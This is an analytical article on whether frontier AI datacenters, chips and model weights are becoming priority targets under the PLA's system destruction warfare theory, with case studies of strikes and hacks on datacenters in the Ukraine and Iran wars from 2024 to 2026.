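# AI datacenters, model weights and military AI systems as targets in system destruction warfare

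## What frontier AI infrastructure is, and the argument that it is a target

Frontier AI infrastructure is the datacenters, chips, electric power, networks, software, staff and stored models that a company or state needs to build and run the most capable AI systems. System destruction warfare is the Chinese military's theory of victory, in which a side wins by paralysing the network that holds an opponent's forces together instead of wearing those forces down. Until 2026, it was a fairly abstract question whether AI infrastructure was becoming a natural target for that kind of war. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) recounts how Iran deliberately struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates that March. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three datacenters of the Russian internet company Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own, according to the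 Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes such attacks as a new front in war. Meanwhile, AI companies were building single campuses able to draw more electricity than the city of San Diego uses.

### The parts

AI chips, or accelerators, perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100. Operators mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. A cluster is a group of chips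 connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one computation. The research organisation Epoch AI defines an AI datacenter as one or more neighbouring buildings, usually within ten kilometres of each other, that run specialised AI hardware under one owner or operator. The operator can divide a datacenter among many jobs and customers.

Power and cooling determine most of the building's design. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a rack of ordinary processors needs five to fifteen kilowatts, while a rack of AI chips can need over a hundred. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. According to Clancy and Naugle, operators have to use liquid cooling above roughly 100 kilowatts per rack, which is one reason they cannot simply fill an old datacenter with new chips. Campuses take power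 from the local grid or from their own plants, and keep generators and batteries for interruptions. Total facility power, which includes cooling and other overhead, is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, the amount the computing hardware alone needs.

Long-distance fibre and undersea cables carry requests and answers between a datacenter and its users, and some companies now link campuses to one another. Most large clusters sit in one building or close together, but Amazon's Project Rainier, which runs Anthropic's Claude models, spans three US states (Albergotti 2025, *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*).

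The machines do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model through weeks or months of computation on very large datasets, and inference runs the finished model for its users. Clancy and Naugle compare training to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and inference to flying it every day. Training draws steady, predictable power, while the load from inference rises and falls with demand and has grown as models take on longer and more complex tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power about evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development, which includes training. Losing training capacity delays a company's next model, while losing inference capacity may force it to cut off people who are using the current one.

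Training produces the model weights, a file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it. The owner can keep copies in several places, so a fire in one building need not destroy the model. A thief can also copy the weights while the owner goes on using them.

Staff and suppliers are easier to overlook. Clancy and Naugle treat skilled workers as an input that a country can expand only after a delay and at high cost. Stanford HAI reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, although a US expansion began operating in 2025. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package next to the processor, is another constraint, and a severe one for China. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's lead over the Chinese chipmaker Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 to 1 in 2026.

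### Size, cost and concentration

The largest known AI datacenter at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI company within Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 megawatts (MW). The next largest were Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW, and the campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

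Epoch AI builds these outside estimates from satellite images, permits, company disclosures and, in some cases, the cooling equipment visible on site. About 80% of the time, an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 could therefore plausibly have anywhere from about 900 to 1,700 MW, and the order of the top three is uncertain. Since a small research group can make such estimates, an owner cannot hide the existence or rough importance of a large campus from a foreign state.

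The sites are also growing fast. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest planned campus Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It had 369 MW of IT power in July 2026, and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that it will reach 2,263 MW in 2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion.

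For campuses already running, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) gives a capital cost of $39.3 billion, and its *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives $31.2 billion for Abilene. All these figures work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW), which suggests that Epoch AI multiplies its power estimates by a standard price. If so, the cost estimates are no more reliable than the power estimates. At the same rate, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion. According to Arnold's *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (2026), the 14 largest publicly owned datacenter operators will spend close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025.

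Vogt and Kollars mistakenly write that a training cluster of over 100,000 GPUs requires 150,000 megawatts. The right number is about 150. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole site draws roughly twice what its chips do, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 MW. Newer chips use more. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 processors and about 210 MW of power, according to the company figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). All 99 datacenters in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15,700 MW of IT power, about a tenth of what the article gives for one cluster. Vogt and Kollars or an editor probably wrote megawatts instead of kilowatts. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on the number.

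Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from these companies and a few others. SpaceXAI owns its chips but lets Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor use Colossus 2. Damage to one campus would therefore affect its owner, the AI developers who rent it, and those developers' customers.

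Use of AI computing power is less concentrated than its ownership. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. No single campus has close to a majority. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which is under 9% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide at the end of 2025, and the world total has grown since.

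The United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI's data on cluster locations. A separate estimate based on who owns the chips puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW and cost about $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026); at the start of November it had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The United States therefore has far more of this infrastructure than China and would lose much more if each side attacked the other's datacenters.

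Some American-run capacity is abroad, closer to likely wars. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's planned Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates will have the computing power of about two million H100 chips in 2028. The Emirati company G42 owns the chips there. Iran has already threatened to destroy the campus.

### The argument in four premises

Several writers conclude from this that datacenters are targets. Clancy and Naugle argue that datacenters become strategic targets once AI becomes an instrument of national power, and they compare them with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Vogt and Kollars call them "key terrain", a military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it. They say this because the sites are large, fixed and costly, they depend on local power, water and data lines, and one attack hurts every organisation that relies on the site.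 Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, urges policymakers to consider protecting the buildings as well as the data.

Applied to system destruction warfare, the argument has four premises.

1. Some militaries plan to win by disabling critical nodes, meaning points whose loss stops a function that the rest of the opponent's system needs and cannot quickly replace.
2. Frontier AI infrastructure is becoming such a node.
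3. An attacker can disable it faster than its owner can restore it.
4. An attacker would judge the gain worth the retaliation.

The conclusion is that frontier AI infrastructure would be a priority target in a war between great powers, meaning that planners would reserve scarce weapons or hidden access to networks for attacking it early in the war. This is a stronger claim than that a missile might hit a datacenter, or that a government might bomb one to punish its owner, and it requires all four premises.

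The evidence for the premise about military plans is mostly textbooks, doctrine and the writings of officers. These show what a military teaches, but its purchases, its exercises and the organisation of its forces are better guides to how it would fight. How the texts define a node also matters, because a commercial datacenter is very different from a command post or a radar.

Whether AI infrastructure is becoming a critical node depends on which military and government functions run on frontier models, which datacenters they run in, and whether the work could move elsewhere or people could do it without AI. A datacenter's price and power draw do not settle this, because a $39 billion campus might mainly serve office workers and programmers whom a military could spare for some months. An attack on a datacenter does not settle it either. Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish American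 companies and their regional customers and to threaten more of the same, which a state can do without believing that it is paralysing anyone's forces. Clancy and Naugle assume that AI becomes an instrument of national power, and accept that this is open to valid debate.

Restoration time is the easiest of the four to measure. The strikes of 2026 left records of outages and repairs, and accidents and cyberattacks on datacenters provide more cases. Construction schedules give a rough idea of the worst case, in which the owner has to start again. Epoch AI estimates that sixteen buildings at New Carlisle took about a year and ten months from early foundations to operation. Wartime chip shortages could make that longer. But an owner with spare capacity at another site might be running again in hours, so regaining the function can take far less time than rebuilding.

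The premise that an attacker would judge the gain worth the retaliation has the thinnest evidence, because no government has yet had to make that decision. Analysts have to rely on past crises, official statements, wargames and theories of deterrence. Iran and Ukraine were both already under attack when they struck, and neither was starting a war with a nuclear power by hitting datacenters on its home territory. Vogt and Kollars think that location gives the United States and China some protection, since most of their datacenters lie inside their own borders, out of reach of "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". A covert cyber operation might look less risky to an attacker who expected to stay hidden. This premise is also in tension with the one about critical nodes, because the more a country's forces depend on its AI infrastructure, the more an enemy gains by disabling it and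 the harder that country is likely to hit back.

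## What system destruction warfare says

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) writes more openly than any other major military about winning by disabling critical nodes. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), written for the American research organisation RAND, reconstructs the theory from Chinese textbooks, journals, newspapers and defence white papers. Engstrom found the subject in hundreds of articles and dozens of textbooks from more than two decades, so the idea is not limited to a few enthusiasts.

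### War between systems

Chinese officers developed the theory by studying American wars. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999, US-led coalitions beat Iraq and Yugoslavia without first having to destroy their armies. Yugoslavia lost even though its forces survived the bombing fairly intact. PLA authors concluded that modern war is a contest between whole networks of headquarters, sensors, weapons and supplies. They call this contest systems confrontation, and system destruction warfare is their theory of how to win it.

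An operational system is the network with which one side fights a campaign. Most PLA authors give it five component systems:

- the command system, which covers headquarters, command posts and the information systems that commanders use
- the firepower strike system, which covers aircraft, missiles, ships, artillery and weapons against satellites
- the information confrontation system, which attacks and defends computer networks and radio signals and runs psychological operations
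- the reconnaissance intelligence system, which finds targets and checks the damage with satellites, aircraft, radars and other sensors
- the support system, which covers supplies, repairs, medical care and transport, and in many texts communications and computing too

Some authors merge these into four and others split them into seven, but the functions are nearly the same in every version. The PLA keeps no complete operational system in peacetime. Commanders assemble one for each campaign and fit it to the opponent, and a large war may need several at once. For a blockade of Taiwan, Engstrom expects at least four: one for the blockade itself, one for air defence, one for missile and air strikes, and one for information operations.

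PLA authors express the value of integration as 1 + 1 > 2, meaning that units that share information can do more together than separately. If a component fails, then 1 + 1 < 2, because undamaged units that relied on it may achieve very little. An attacker who can cause this does not need to sink every ship or shoot down every aircraft.

According to a 2010 PLA book that Engstrom quotes, an enemy whose operational system cannot function "loses the will and ability to resist". Wuthnow's teaching slides for the US National Defense University, *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (2026), add the condition that the attacker's own system must keep working in the meantime.

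The wars that the PLA studied support the quotation's first claim better than its second. An army that gets no orders and cannot find its targets loses much of its ability to fight, as Iraq's did in 1991. It is much less clear that its government also loses the will to fight. Iraq left Kuwait only after a ground offensive. Yugoslavia gave in after 78 days of bombing that also hit bridges, factories and the power grid, and historians still argue about how much the bombing mattered compared with Russian diplomacy and the threat of invasion. Both countries were far weaker than their attackers, and neither had nuclear weapons.

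### The four kinds of target

PLA authors tell planners to first work out how much each part of the enemy's system contributes to the whole and where the bottlenecks are. They describe four kinds of target, which an attacker can hit with bombs and missiles or with jamming and cyberattacks. Engstrom lists them in rough order of importance, though PLA authors still debate the order.

The flow of information is the first target, because every other function depends on it. Planners look for the main data links and network sites, above all those that keep commanders informed. They aim to leave parts of the enemy's force "information isolated", so that an airbase, for example, has undamaged aircraft but no information on where to send them. The coalition did something like this in 1991 when it bombed Iraqi telephone exchanges and communications towers to cut Baghdad off from its army in Kuwait.

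Essential factors, which some translators call essential elements, are the capabilities a force cannot do without, such as command, reconnaissance, firepower, protection and supply. An attacker can take one away without destroying much equipment. In 1999, Yugoslav crews kept their air defence radars off for much of the war because they feared missiles that home in on radar signals. Many of their launchers survived but protected far less than they could have. Engstrom found little detail in Chinese writing about which factors to attack, and filled in the list from what PLA authors say their own forces need. The list is therefore a poor guide to what the PLA would target in an American force.

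The operational architecture is the physical network behind those capabilities, made up of command posts, sensor sites and launch units. Iraq's air defences in 1991 relied on a national centre in Baghdad and several regional ones, which passed radar reports to missile batteries and fighter bases. Coalition aircraft attacked both the centres and the radars on the first night of the war. Destroying an architecture takes far more weapons than cutting a few links, and Engstrom notes that it could require many successful precision strikes across a wide area.

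Time sequence and tempo concern the cycle in which a force finds a target, orders an attack, carries it out and checks the result. In Engstrom's example, the PLA destroys a weapon just before the weapon receives its order to fire. The enemy has to notice the loss, pick another weapon and start the cycle again, and by then the target may have moved. Tempo is the speed at which the whole force operates. PLA authors suggest disrupting it with surprise moves, such as withdrawing ahead of an assault so that the enemy finds nothing to hit.

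According to Engstrom, the PLA's own support system includes commercial communications networks, which add capacity and spare routes, and a computing platform that runs AI software and draws on "widely distributed" high-performance machines. Officers who think of their own forces this way would probably see a datacenter that ran an enemy's command software as part of the enemy's system. They would have less reason to hit a training cluster, since a model that is months from completion can't help forces already fighting. However, some Chinese authors now discuss computing power as a target in its own right.

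### What changed after 2018

Later Chinese writing keeps the aim of paralysing the enemy's system and gives AI a growing role in achieving it. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a later RAND study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, calls the Chinese approach "akin to but broader than" network-centric warfare, the American idea of linking all sensors and weapons through a shared network. They expect the PLA to seek control of information at the start of a war and then to strike command, information and supply nodes at long range. Much of their evidence comes from the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a book by the PLA's Academy of Military Science that names leadership institutions, command centres and information hubs as the centres of gravity in an enemy's system.

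The 2020 book of the same title comes from a different institution, the PLA's National Defense University. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes it as a core textbook for senior officers. It has new material on "intelligentization", the PLA's term for the shift to war in which AI does much of the sensing, deciding and fighting. The previous stage, "informatization", meant linking forces through information networks.

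Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, argues that the 2020 book made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. That seems too strong. In the passage that the Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* cites from the book, officers are only asked to pay close attention to the changes that AI brings and to supply forward-looking theory. The book's operational guidance still includes system destruction campaigns against critical nodes. The latest entry in Wuthnow's list of official Chinese strategies, for 2019, is still "informationized local wars". In March 2026 a Chinese military spokesman named intelligentization as a defence spending priority for the first time. Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提“智能化”*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese military expert who said that this work had only just begun.

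Wuthnow also lists multi-domain precision warfare as a new core operational concept. The slides describe a closely related idea, in which the PLA combines ordinary precision strikes with big data and AI to assess and target an enemy's operational system. Wuthnow uses the new names almost interchangeably with system destruction warfare. Here the attacker uses AI to find nodes, and the slides do not list the enemy's AI as a target.

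Wang Ronghui, a former associate professor at a PLA engineering academy, introduced the broader theory of dissipative warfare in the official newspaper *PLA Daily* in May 2023 and returned to it in September 2025. Wang borrows the idea of entropy, or disorder, from physics. Each side tries to keep its own system orderly while increasing disorder in the other's, until the opponent can no longer act as a whole. Wang thinks information, algorithms and network structures now matter more than population, raw materials and industry, which decide wars of attrition. The contest can continue in peacetime, and it relies more on economic blockade and political isolation than on bloodshed because nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous.

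If Wang is right, datacenters take over some of the importance that steelworks and tank factories had in 1943, because they produce and run the algorithms. Wang does not draw that conclusion, and says that attackers should shift their attention from physical things such as factories to the functions and order of the enemy's "war system". According to Engstrom, PLA authors use this term for something larger than an operational system, at the level of national strategy. Infrastructure far from any front fits more easily into a war system than into an operational system.

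The theory came up again in August 2026, when *PLA Daily* ran a group of articles on the lessons of Ukraine and the future of war. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, only the 13 August article argues that attrition will eventually give way to dissipative warfare. The others cover cheap drones, the speed of innovation, and the use of AI in drone swarms and long-range strikes. The institute infers that the PLA sees the war in Ukraine as a passing phase on the way to AI-dominated war. It describes the target in the 13 August article as the enemy's operational system, which is narrower than Wang's "war system", and cites the Jamestown Foundation's analysis alongside the article. The institute's English summary is too brief to show whether the Chinese author meant something narrower.

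The Jamestown Foundation thought in 2025 that the PLA would probably adopt dissipative warfare to some degree, mainly because *PLA Daily* had featured the idea twice and it fits the 2020 textbook. It acknowledged that no further public discussion had followed and that it was too early to judge any effect on planning. By then the newspaper's military forum had published about 130 articles on AI since 2023. One more piece appeared a year later, so dissipative warfare is still an active proposal, but some way from doctrine.

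### How far it reaches beyond the battlefield

The older texts give some support for a target list that goes beyond headquarters, sensors and weapons. The PLA's joint fire strike campaign, an attack by missiles, aircraft and artillery, can aim to destroy or sabotage important "military, political, or economic targets" and to wear down the enemy's morale. Burke and colleagues quote Chinese strategists who think the physical battlefield is shrinking while the wider war spreads into politics, the economy and diplomacy.

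Other Chinese writing is more restrained. It contrasts the total wars of the past, which targeted cities and whole economies, with "local wars" for limited goals. It also warns that striking strategic targets could put the aims of the war and China's long-term development at risk, even if the strike helps to keep the initiative. *Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) concludes that PLA planners applying systems confrontation have generally avoided civilian targets to limit collateral damage and escalation. That leaves military sites and sites with both military and civilian uses, and many datacenters could have both uses.

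Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga describe an article that breaks with this restraint. It appeared in March 2025 in *Military Art*, the PLA's leading internal journal of military theory, and two of its authors work at the Academy of Military Science. The article treats an entire city, unnamed but clearly Taipei, as the system to attack. It proposes combining a blockade, precision strikes and propaganda to break the population's will to fight. The targets include civilian infrastructure that supports military operations, such as electrical substations. The article advises against hitting power plants and reservoirs, which would be hard to rebuild after the war. China would have to run Taiwan afterwards, so it has a reason to spare them that would not apply to infrastructure in the United States, where restraint would have to come from fear of retaliation.

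The article also fits a wider strategy that the PLA calls national total war, in which countries fight with all their institutions, including civilian ones. Chinese analysts drew part of this from Ukraine, where Starlink, an American company's satellite network, carried military communications. They already count a private company's service as part of an enemy's strength, and could see a cloud provider the same way.

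The most widely reported Chinese proposal of this kind, though also the weakest as evidence, is a May 2025 article in the magazine *Naval and Merchant Ships* on 30 to 40 "super critical" targets in Taiwan. Liu summarised it for the *South China Morning Post* in *Systems collapse could knock out Taiwan without a fight, military magazine says*. Attacking these targets at the right moment would supposedly cause a chain of failures in power, water, transport and communications, and Taiwan would give up without a fight. The magazine calls this "urban collapse warfare".

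A software agent running on large language models wrote the list of targets in *How to Leverage the "Butterfly Effect" to Cause the Collapse* (Su 2026, translated by the US Naval War College). According to Su, the agent used public information from the internet and produced more than 16,000 characters in under seven minutes. According to the introduction, the conclusions may not match the actual circumstances. The list is therefore not evidence that PLA planners have studied Taiwan's infrastructure and settled on 30 to 40 sites.

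The magazine belongs to China's state shipbuilding corporation. The translators take it seriously because it feeds ideas to the Chinese defence sector, and because the article shows Chinese analysts using AI and network modelling to look for points where a small disruption might spread. Those are fair reasons, but the magazine has far less standing than *Military Art*, which is overseen by the Central Military Commission, China's highest military body. Strait Thunder 2025A, a PLA exercise from the same spring, is a better sign of real interest in infrastructure. The PLA released footage of an attack on a mock liquefied natural gas plant, so its forces at least practised striking an energy site.

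All of this concerns Taiwan. Wuthnow's slides distinguish system destruction warfare from "strategic deterrence". System destruction warfare targets America's military centre of gravity, the forces it would send to the western Pacific. Strategic deterrence targets the political centre of gravity, using nuclear, space and cyber weapons to persuade American leaders to stay out. An attack on a datacenter in Ohio would look more like an attempt to put pressure on Washington than to paralyse a fleet, unless the fleet relied on that datacenter. Cyberattacks do not weaken with distance, but Wuthnow expects many of China's conventional capabilities to fall off sharply away from the mainland.

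### American and Russian counterparts

The idea of paralysing an enemy by hitting the right points is older than the PLA's version. John Warden, a US Air Force colonel whose planning team helped shape the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, pictured an enemy state as five rings. Leadership is at the centre, followed by essentials such as electricity and oil, then transport infrastructure, the population, and the armed forces on the outside. He wanted air forces to strike the inner rings at the same time, to paralyse the state before its army lost a battle. Electricity ranks much higher in this model than among Engstrom's four kinds of target, where information comes first.

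American planners later developed effects-based operations, which start from the effect a commander wants and work back to the actions that should produce it. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, told the command to stop using the method, arguing that it required a degree of prediction that is impossible against a thinking enemy. The same objection applies to the PLA's search for bottlenecks, since the enemy will reroute, improvise and repair. It applies more strongly to urban collapse warfare, which depends on a long chain of failures happening as planned.

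Russia's counterpart is the strategic operation for the destruction of critically important targets. Russian military writing describes it as long-range strikes, mainly with conventional weapons, on military and economic facilities that the enemy state depends on. The main purpose is to convince enemy leaders that continuing the war will do too much harm. Because economic sites are intended targets, a large commercial datacenter fits the Russian concept more easily than it fits the core of system destruction warfare.

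Russia's strikes on Ukraine's power grid since October 2022 are the closest thing to a test of the Russian idea. They caused long blackouts, but Ukraine kept repairing the grid with foreign help and was still fighting four years later. The test is imperfect because the strikes began more than seven months into the war, when Ukraine had already mobilised and allies were sending it equipment. Still, it is evidence against the belief that a country gives up when its infrastructure fails.

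### Limits of the evidence

No war has tested the Chinese theory. The PLA has fought no major campaign since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so Burke and colleagues treat its operational concepts as the best available guide to how it would fight. The published concepts describe a force that China wants to have, and Engstrom warned in 2018 that much of the operational system was aspirational, including the network meant to link every unit. The PLA may also keep its most important ideas and actual target lists out of print.

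The PLA's purchases and reorganisation fit the theory. Wuthnow points to long-range anti-ship missiles, anti-satellite weapons, jamming equipment and cyber units, all of which can attack nodes. A military with no theory of systems would also want missiles that can sink aircraft carriers, so these capabilities are weaker evidence than the creation of the Strategic Support Force around the start of 2016. That force brought space, cyber and electronic warfare together, as a military that puts information first would need to do. China dissolved it in 2024 and divided its work among separate arms for space, cyberspace and information support.

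The PLA's habits may make system destruction warfare harder to carry out. Timing a strike to break an enemy's decision cycle requires officers who can act fast across services. But PLA leaders micromanage and make decisions by consensus, according to Wuthnow, and only 18% of senior officers had served in both a regional command and a Central Military Commission department in the previous ten years. Wuthnow nevertheless judges that the ideas, organisation and technology are already in place.

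Chinese sources also differ widely in authority. China's official 2015 defence white paper calls for victory in "system-vs-system operations", and the core textbooks teach the same approach. The megacity article is a proposal in an internal debate, and Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga say the megacity concept is not yet doctrine. *PLA Daily* commentaries are often one officer's argument. The authoritative texts are good evidence that the PLA means to attack command networks and information hubs. The evidence that it sees attacks on civilian infrastructure as a route to victory comes mainly from less authoritative sources.

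Translation makes this even less clear. Chinese has several words that English translators render as "system", and Engstrom found Chinese authors using different ones for the same component, in one case within the same dictionary. English readers can easily miss a shift from an operational system to a national war system, the shift that would make a commercial datacenter part of the system. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's English version of the textbook, *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, is a machine translation, and the institute tells readers to expect errors.

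American analysts also rely on one another's work. Wuthnow's 2026 table of the four kinds of target comes directly from Engstrom's 2018 study, and Burke and colleagues draw on several of the same Chinese textbooks, most published between 2009 and 2014. *China's liquid warfighting shift and its implications for possible future conflict* (Swan and Mutschler, 2024) calls system destruction warfare China's prevailing concept, and nobody in this literature seriously disputes that. But most of the detail about what the PLA would hit comes from books written before frontier AI datacenters existed.

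## Attacks on datacenters in war, 2024 to 2026

Since the start of 2024, attackers in two wars have wiped, burned or bombed more than a dozen datacenters. These cases show what stopped working and how long it took to restore, which the Chinese textbooks do not.

The attacker's aim matters as much as the damage, because only attacks meant to paralyze the enemy fit system destruction warfare. An attacker who wants paralysis picks a target because the enemy's forces or government can't function without it. Punishment means harming the enemy until it gives in, and almost anything valuable will do as a target. Retaliation answers an earlier attack, often with a similar one, to show that such attacks have consequences. Governments tend to give whichever reason suits them, so the choice of target and the effects are usually better evidence of the aim than official statements.

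### Hacks on OwenCloud and Bank Sepah

In April 2024 Ukrainian media reported that a hacking group called Blackjack had wiped OwenCloud, a Russian cloud service that companies use to monitor industrial equipment remotely. They linked the group to Ukraine's security service and, citing sources, said it had destroyed about 300 terabytes of data on some 400 virtual and 42 physical servers. More than 10,000 organisations supposedly used the service, including arms manufacturers and energy companies. That January, hackers had disrupted Parkovy, a datacenter in Kyiv whose customers included the Ukrainian state energy company Naftogaz.

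The OwenCloud figures all come from the attackers' side. The number of customers is also weak evidence of how much each one relied on the service, since a factory that loses remote monitoring can often send someone to read the gauges. The choice of target suggests that the hackers wanted to hamper Russian military industry, but there is no public sign that arms production slowed.

In June 2025, during Israel's air campaign against Iran, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow hacked Bank Sepah. The bank serves the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the part of Iran's armed forces that protects the regime and runs most of its missile programme. The group said it had destroyed all of the bank's data, according to Middle East Forum's *Israel’s Military Pressure Joined by Cyberattack on Iranian Regime Bank*, and Iranians posted videos of cash machines that weren't working. Nine months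 later the bank was processing military salaries again. Either the hackers exaggerated or the bank had copies they didn't reach.

### The strikes on Amazon in March 2026

The first known air strikes on commercial cloud datacenters came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. Banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software failed across the region. Many people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not hail a taxi, pay for things or check their bank balance, according to an article on the Chinese portal China.com.

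Amazon lengthened its recovery estimates as its staff learned more. In one of its first notices, it expected to restore connections within several hours, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. In a later notice, it expected recovery to take at least a day and advised customers to restore their backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. By 3 March it was warning of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

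Iran very probably aimed at the two Emirati sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that Shahed drones are easily accurate enough to hit a building that large, and that Iran had been striking other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely.

Sources disagree about whether Iran meant to hit Amazon's data center in Bahrain. RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Amazon wrote only that a drone had struck close to its facility, which could mean a miss or an attack on something else. But Iran's Fars news agency announced that Iran had deliberately targeted the site (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Fars has close ties to the IRGC and an interest in presenting accidental damage as a success, so its claim is weak evidence. Bahrain also hosts the headquarters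 of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, so Iran had many other possible targets there.

Fars gave an odd reason for the attack, saying that Iran struck "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If that was the purpose, Iran had not yet identified the centers as critical nodes.

RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these datacenters. It suggests that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, make ordinary people feel the effects of the war and warn companies that support the US military, with any military damage as a bonus. The US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work, and Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim. On this evidence, the March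 strikes were mainly punishment. They disrupted civilian life, but there is no sign that they hindered the American and Israeli campaign.

### Strikes on Iranian datacenters

Bombs and missiles hit Iranian datacenters too. On 11 March a missile destroyed a Bank Sepah building in Tehran while the bank was processing military salaries, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post described the building as the bank's datacenter and expected the bank to be unable to pay salaries for a while. Iran's foreign minister called it a bank branch "full of employees". Geopolitical Monitor attributed the strike to the United States and Israel.

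This attack fits the logic of system destruction warfare more closely than any other in the Iran war. Geopolitical Monitor argues that the two countries see Iranian banks as a critical node that keeps the regime going, and an army that isn't paid may eventually stop fighting. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) instead describes an American attack on an Iranian datacenter as a response to Iran's strikes. If CNN means Bank Sepah, the 2025 hack is evidence against that explanation, because someone tried to disable the bank long before Iran attacked an Amazon site.

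The missile strike's effect is hard to isolate because an apparent cyberattack had disrupted Bank Sepah and another state bank, Bank Melli, the day before. Online banking was still down on the day of the strike, but card payments worked. No public evidence shows how long soldiers went without pay, or whether any fought less because of it.

On 6 April an air strike hit the information technology centre of Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's leading technical university. The centre's servers supported the country's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). An economics professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down. In an open letter asking universities abroad to condemn the attack, the university's president said it had lost critical infrastructure, servers and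 research data built up over decades (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). The president had reason to stress the damage, but if decades of data were lost, the university kept too few copies elsewhere.

The letter blames the United States and Israel, but neither country claimed the strike. A student newsletter at another university reported that the damaged parts of the campus had done drone research, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned Sharif for alleged cooperation with military and nuclear bodies. Drone research, or a wish to damage Iranian science in general, would explain a strike on the computers behind a national AI platform as well as an intent to attack AI would. By the university's count, strikes had hit more than thirty Iranian educational and academic institutions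 by then.

### Iran's lists and the second attack on Bahrain

Iran published its targets only after the first strikes. After the attack on Bank Sepah, the news agency Tasnim listed possible targets, including the offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia in the Gulf countries and Israel, according to Oman Observer's *Iran signals it will hit US, Israeli economic and tech targets*. Tasnim wrote that the war was expanding into "infrastructure warfare". CNN counts 29 sites on an IRGC list from the early days of the war, some of which belong to Palantir, which makes software for the US military. In April the IRGC also threatened Apple.

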